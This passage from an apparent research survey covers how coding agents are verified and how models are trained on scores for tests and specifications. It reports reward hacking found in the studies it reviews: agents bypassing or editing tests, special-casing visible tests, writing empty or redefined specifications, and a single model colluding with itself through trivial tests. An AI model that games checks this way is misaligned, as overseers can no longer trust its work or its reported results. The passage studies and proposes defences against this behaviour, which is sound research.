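The obvious remedy is to have one agent do the work and another write or apply the check. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested both self-review and separate reviewers in a system where a planning agent had learned to bypass tests and passed this strategy on to the coding agents. When the coding agents were asked to review their own code, every model produced fewer hacks, but most still produced some. Separate reviewers blocked most of the hacks, and several let through almost none, but even the best also rejected genuine solutions.

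These reviewers did much better than the ones in Cuadron and Gupta's study, probably because code that bypasses a test often looks suspicious, while an ordinary mistake may look like correct code. A separate reviewer is therefore better protection against blatant gaming than against ordinary mistakes. Most reviewers also accepted more hacks when they could see that the code had passed the default tests, so it is better to hide that result from them.

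There is less evidence on separate test writers. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes AgentCoder, an earlier system in which a separate agent designs the tests, but its purpose was to produce better code, not to judge the code independently. The experiment by Huang and colleagues described earlier indirectly supports separating the roles, since models wrote worse tests after seeing incorrect code. This suggests that the test writer should work from the request without seeing the solution. A second copy of the same model may not be enough, because both copies can misread the request in the same way.

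### Fixing and protecting the criterion

Fixing the criterion before work begins prevents an agent from lowering it when the work gets hard. None of these studies isolates the effect of fixing it early, but SpecBench and *Building to the Test* show that this isn't enough, because agents fitted their work to tests that had been fixed in advance.

Hiding the tests is more effective. In ImpossibleBench, hiding them reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on those tasks and prevented agents from editing the tests, which helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly that way. Read-only access didn't stop agents from writing special cases for the tests they could see.

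Showing agents more of the tests had mixed results in SpecBench. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

A fixed criterion can also be wrong, so an agent needs an honest way to object. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

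Formal specifications need similar protection. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes a Dafny program and its proof for a given specification. Before accepting the result, the software checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still there and that the proof contains no unproved assumptions. This check can still miss a change in meaning. If a postcondition requires a list to be "sorted", the agent can redefine "sorted" so that every list qualifies, without changing the postcondition's text. A language model therefore reviews the file for such tricks. The paper doesn't measure how many either check catches.

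### Scoring the work independently

An outside verdict can help even when it contains very little information. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair after each failed request, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. However, the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked.

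The outside check doesn't have to be perfect. In a test with two models, completion fell by at most 2 points when the check wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, but most of the benefit disappeared when it rejected half of the correct submissions.

More detailed feedback helped more. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, one round of naming the failed tests worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. But the agents in *Building to the Test* fitted their work to the suite even though they saw only the tests' names and whether they passed. An evaluator who gives this kind of feedback should therefore base the final score only on a second set of checks whose results the agent never sees.

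## Training models on scores for tests and specifications

A score for how well a model writes tests or specifications can also become the target of its training. One round works like this:

1. The model writes several criteria for the same task, such as eight specifications for one program.
2. Software runs each criterion on good and bad candidates and calculates a score.
3. In fine-tuning, developers keep the best-scoring criteria and train a model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.
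4. In reinforcement learning, the updated model then writes new criteria and the cycle repeats.

Rubricon follows the first two steps when it chooses among five draft rubrics, but it doesn't change the model. Training makes flaws in the score more serious, because the model gets better at whatever earns the reward, including writing criteria that score well but check little.

### Why verification alone rewards empty specifications

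*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs. A response earns 0.05 if it contains Dafny code, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if Dafny proves that the program satisfies the specification, and up to 0.50 more for ruling out wrong results. A response that fails one stage gets nothing from the later ones.

The last part matters because an empty specification always verifies. Suppose a model can write either an empty specification or a full one, which Dafny proves only 40% of the time.

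| Specification | Average reward without the last part | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full | 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.52 |

If the reward includes nothing beyond verification, training pushes the model towards the empty specification. Even with the last part of the reward, the full specification scores only slightly higher than the empty one, and it scores lower if proofs succeed less than 37.5% of the time. After training, the largest SpecRL model had about 10% of its attempts verified on the main test. Huang and colleagues therefore give a reward of zero to obviously empty conditions, such as a postcondition of "true". They also give zero to responses that alter the program or tell Dafny to assume something without proof. A less obvious empty condition, such as a list having a length of at least 0, might still get through.

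### Rewarding the wrong results a specification rules out

SpecRL has a language model propose inputs and runs the program on them to get the correct results. The language model then suggests, for the same inputs, wrong results that a loose specification might allow.

One program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it returns 5. Three of the four wrong cases pair that list with 14 (the sum), 100 and 3, and the fourth pairs an empty list with 99. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every item rejects only the 3, so its total reward is 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625. Also requiring the result to be in the list rules out 14 and 100, which raises the reward to 0.875. The specification gets the full 1.0 only if it covers empty lists too.

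The researchers tested the trained models on 232 longer programs from programming contests. With eight attempts per program, the largest model wrote at least one verified specification for 16.8% of the programs, up from 11.2% before this training. Its average completeness, measured as the share of wrong results rejected, rose from 18.2% to 24.3%.

With the full reward, a smaller model's completeness was 22.2%. When the reward covered verification but not the rejection of wrong results, completeness was 19.1% and fewer specifications verified. A vague specification can make it impossible to verify programs that call the specified one, because Dafny uses only the called program's specification when it checks the caller.

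Rewarding rejection without verification gave the highest completeness, 29.4%, but the share of attempts that verified fell below the 1.7% measured before training. Some of the specifications that failed to verify may have been true but too hard to prove, and others may have ruled out correct results.

Huang and colleagues also compared SpecRL with a reward that gives full marks once a specification is provably at least as strong as a reference. In one task, a program searches a list for a name. The reference required only that a match exist if the program reports one, which rejected two of eight wrong results. A model trained with this reward added a condition about the first item in the list. Its specification rejected five of the eight and already earned full marks, so strengthening it further would not have raised the reward. The model trained with SpecRL wrote a specification that covered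 the whole list and rejected all eight.

SpecRL treats the program as correct, so a specification that copies a bug can earn the maximum reward.

### Choosing examples by how well tests separate patches

Lu and colleagues used scores like those in SWEPatchTest to choose fine-tuning examples. They trained four versions of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model. The baseline learned from 1.9 billion tokens of logs in which agents repaired bugs. The other three learned from the same logs plus logs of an agent writing tests:

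- *Reference-selected*: 2 billion tokens, chosen by whether the tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix.
- *Patch-selected*: 2 billion tokens from the same collection, chosen by how well the tests rejected wrong patches and accepted correct ones.
- *Patch-selected, larger*: those 2 billion tokens and 2 billion more chosen in the same way.

The last three columns show the average share of bugs each version repaired on three versions of SWE-bench.

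| Training data | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Joint validation | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.75% | 25.28% | 1.29% | 67.53% | 55.08% | 46.56% |
| Reference-selected | 59.00% | 43.98% | 2.26% | 69.47% | 62.05% | 48.97% |
| Patch-selected | 64.37% | 50.27% | 3.23% | 70.24% | 63.02% | 49.18% |
| Patch-selected, larger | 72.14% | 51.62% | 3.88% | 71.84% | 63.30% | 50.70% |

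Joint validation tripled, but only from 8 to 24 of 619 tasks. The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant for both patch-selected versions but not for the reference-selected one. The researchers didn't test whether the six-task gap between the two ways of selecting examples was significant.

Most of the improvement in repair came from adding test-writing logs, whichever way they were selected. On SWE-bench Multilingual, reference-selected logs added about 7 points, and selecting them by patches instead added about 1 more. No version was trained on extra repair logs instead of test-writing logs, so some of the gain may come from training on more data. But the models trained on test-writing also finished repairs in fewer steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the average fell from 107 steps to 81 with the largest set.

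### Training the solver and the test writer together

A fixed collection of wrong solutions can become too easy as a model improves. Several groups therefore train a solver and a test writer together, so the solver keeps supplying new mistakes. An early example, *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), had a model write both solutions and tests, and trained it on pairs in which the solution passed the test. This risks training the model on errors, because a wrong solution can pass a wrong test.

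Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this danger by using some trusted tests to label the solutions. Their system, CURE, rewards each new test as follows:

- If the test passes every correct solution, its reward is the number of wrong solutions it rejects.
- If it fails any correct solution, its reward is minus the number of wrong solutions it passes.

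Suppose the model writes four delivery programs. Two are correct, one charges everybody 5, and one makes delivery free only above 50.

| Test | Correct programs passed | Wrong programs passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 50 costs 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | +2 |
| An order of 60 costs 0 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | +1 |
| An order of 10 costs 5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| An order of 10 costs 1,000 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
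| An order of 50 costs 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −2 |

A test that passes or rejects every solution earns 0. Wang and colleagues warn that a simpler reward for passing all the correct solutions would encourage trivial tests, since the test at 10 would then earn as much as the one at 50. However, if all the solutions to a problem are wrong, their formula gives the highest possible reward to a test that rejects everything, so training should leave out such problems or add a known correct solution.

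Using one model to write both code and tests creates another incentive to write easy tests. The model can write trivial tests that its own code will pass, and the reward for the code makes up for any penalty on the tests. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-collusion. Code-A1 instead trains two separate models, a solver rewarded for passing tests and a test writer rewarded for making the solver fail. Trusted solutions supply the expected results, and the solver must also retry tests that earlier solutions failed.

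Separate models can still settle on easy tests if the reward is wrong. When Code-A1 rewarded the test writer only for valid tests, the test writer produced trivial ones. When the reward counted only difficulty, training became unstable, and a combined measure of test accuracy and mutation score fell from 7.14 to 3.94. Weighting validity and difficulty equally worked best. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes the opposite danger, that a model rewarded for defeating a solver can win by setting unfair tests.

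The evidence that two models are better than one is weak. In the largest version, Code-A1 scored 19.74 on the combined measure, compared with 19.52 for a single model trained on both jobs and 14.72 for the untrained model. The single model couldn't see the code it was testing, a restriction meant to prevent collusion, so the comparison doesn't show how often collusion would have happened without the restriction.

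### When the solver and the test writer share a mistake

Training can't correct a model's misunderstanding if the same misunderstanding produces the expected answers. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) taught a small model to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote practice tasks and programs to solve them, and the programs' outputs became the expected answers. In the first round, the expected answers matched the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds of this training, the model gave the right answer on at most 3% of the test questions that exposed the mistake.

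When a model without the misreading wrote the programs, that share rose to between 23% and 58% across four runs. This is close to a best case, since the researchers knew which model had the right understanding. The corrected model also made a new mistake. When the limit was missing from the list, it increasingly counted the nearest number above the limit. Questions that only checked the original misreading would not have revealed this.

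Agreement is an even weaker signal when nothing filters the tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what Python programs print, using tasks it wrote itself. One reward scored each answer by the share of the model's other answers that matched it, right or wrong. A filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice kept accuracy at about 67%. Without the filter, accuracy fell from 14% before training to below 1%, while the answers agreed almost perfectly. Rewarding correct answers didn't prevent the collapse either, because the training data filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous. The experiment concerns tasks and answers, but a model that writes both tests and solutions could produce the same kind of false agreement.

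### Repairing checkers before training on them

Developers can also improve the checkers that supply rewards. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues first moved each checker out of the agent's reach. A model then looked for ways to pass without doing the task, and a model repaired any weaknesses found. The software kept a repair only if known good solutions still passed, a new honest attempt passed, and a review found that the repair preserved the task.

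Models weaker than Claude Opus 5 made the repairs. The table shows the share of Opus 5's attempts to cheat that succeeded before and after the repairs.

| Tasks | Cheating attempts | Cheating attempts that could read the checker | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| KernelBench (53) | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
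| SETA (155) | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

Of the 295 tasks on which Opus 5 had cheated without seeing the checker, 201 had no successful attack in three tries after the repairs. The agents were told to cheat, so these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Attackers who could read the checker did succeed, which is a concern for training because an agent may learn much about a checker over many attempts. Zeng and colleagues leave the use of repaired checkers in training to future work.

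### Predicting a test's quality without running it

Running every new test on many mutants is slow. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read the code and a new test and predict whether the test will run successfully, raise coverage and raise the mutation score. The training labels came from running real tests in Java, Python and Go.

The best model's F1 was 0.69 for predicting whether tests would run successfully, 0.76 for coverage and 0.63 for mutation score. It did worse on most measures with tests that newer models had written for other projects. Predictions for that whole set took less than three hours, even with a larger model, while building and running everything took several days.

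A model trained on the predictor's ratings could learn to write more useless tests. The predictor rated 27% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tests as useful, but only 8% were, so at least two-thirds of the tests it approved were useless. Bruches and colleagues haven't yet trained a model this way. It seems safer to use the predictor to decide which tests to run first, and to base the reward on the actual run.

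### Which scores are safe to train on

A score based only on rejection is a poor target because the easiest way to raise it is to reject everything. In the work on hardening checkers, someone who measured only cheating would have chosen the worse of two versions. Without the checks that protected honest solutions, cheating by agents that could read the checker fell from 63.1% in the main experiment to 57.5%, but the pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 91.2% to 71.2%.

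Checking tests against only one correct solution can still reward over-strict tests. If one mutant of the delivery program changes only the wording of the error message, a reward based on mutation score is higher for a test that checks for the exact message. Including several correct programs with different messages removes that advantage.

Training on mutation score can still improve the tests a model writes. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with a reward that weighted mutation score at 0.8, passing on the reference program at 0.2, and coverage at zero. The reward also included a bonus for suites that no other attempt matched or beat with fewer tests. The trained model's suites rejected 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests. Suites from *MIST-RL* (2026), which credits each new test only for mutants that earlier tests missed, rejected 31.3% with an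 average of 4.7 tests.

Ockhamareto prepares its mutants before training, so a model can learn to catch only the kinds of fault in that fixed set. If most mutants change a threshold, for example, the model may become very good at testing thresholds but learn little about two features that fail together. Testing the model on new functions shows that it hasn't just memorized particular mutants, but the mutants of those functions may have the same gaps. Replacing some mutants during training, or adding real wrong solutions, would make this narrow learning less likely.

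Developers should also keep a separate set of correct and wrong solutions from projects that never appear in training, as Lu and colleagues did. If the training score keeps rising while the score on the separate set stays flat or falls, the model is probably learning to exploit weaknesses in the scoring.
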